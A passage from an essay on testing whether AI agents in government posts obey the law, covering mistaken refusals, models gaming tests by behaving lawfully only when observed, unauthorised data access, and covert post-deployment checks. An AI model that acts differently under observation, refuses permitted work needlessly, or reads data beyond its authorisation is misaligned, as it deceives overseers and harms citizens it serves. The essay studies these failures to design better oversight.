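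The agent could reduce the damage by asking a human in doubtful cases and refusing only in clear ones. Limiting the agent to the most important laws would also help. Any test should measure mistaken refusals as well as violations, because otherwise an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Obedience to the law can also be a fault. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. A law-following AI official would carry out a cruel order if it was legal, whereas some human officials would resign. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the law is not a complete guide to morality. They still prefer the law to ethical rules chosen by an AI company, because a democratic legislature can change the law and voters can replace the legislature. This argument is much weaker in a country where voters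 can't replace the legislature.

### Slower adoption

Testing would also delay useful systems, and a foreign government that skipped it might get ahead. The requirement would be easier to justify if it covered only powers like policing and prosecution, where a few months' delay is unlikely to be a disaster. Testing could speed up adoption later if courts and the public became more willing to trust agents that had passed. But an agency whose managers are judged on how quickly they adopt AI, as in the Emirates, would have a strong incentive to describe its agents as low-risk to avoid testing.

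### Passing the test without obeying

An agent might obey the law during a test but not afterwards. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers cheated deliberately, but a model can also learn to behave differently when it detects a test. Okamoto and colleagues put Penny in a realistic office chat partly to avoid this.

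A test also needs many trials. If an agent refuses every unlawful order in 25 trials, its true failure rate could still be more than 10%. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 unlawful orders, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of orders they had tried. Judging by the experiment with Penny, they should at least try urgent deadlines, small fines and pressure from superiors.

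Testers should also look at how the agent reached its result. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) proposes a test that follows agents through a whole task in which success conflicts with the rules. The test covers, for instance, whether an agent checked that it had authorisation and avoided opening data it didn't need. An agent that reads an applicant's medical file without permission has broken the law even if it then makes the right decision on the benefit claim.

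Testing would have to continue after deployment. An inspector could send agents fake unlawful orders at random during ordinary work, with safeguards against real harm if an agent carried one out. If the fakes looked like real orders, an agent that obeyed the law only when observed would have to obey it all the time. The agency would also have to repeat the main test after every significant update.

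### Should governments just ban AI from these posts?

Keeping AI agents out of the most dangerous posts altogether would be simpler, because a ban needs no definition of law-following and no test that an agent could cheat. O'Keefe and colleagues don't rule out a ban, but they give several reasons for scepticism. Citizens would lose the benefits of faster and cheaper services. Governments may need trusted AI to supervise other AI that humans can no longer check by themselves. A government that abstained might also eventually start using AI agents in these posts if its rivals did.

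These arguments are stronger against a general ban than against a narrow one. A state can use AI to check tax returns and still require humans to run its prisons, and rivalry with China is no reason to let AI decide who gets medicine.

The bigger weakness of a narrow ban is that a human warden could comply with it by approving whatever the software suggests. Rozenshtein has the same worry about laws requiring a human to take part in each decision. Even if governments reserved the posts for humans, they would probably need to test powerful advisory systems too.

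For now, limiting governments to AI that is built to obey the law may differ little from a ban. None of the twelve models that Okamoto and colleagues tested obeyed a purchasing rule under every kind of pressure. If stronger models did no better on unlawful orders, they would all fail a serious test and be kept out of prisons and prosecutors' offices. The policies would differ once an agent passed, because a ban would still exclude it.
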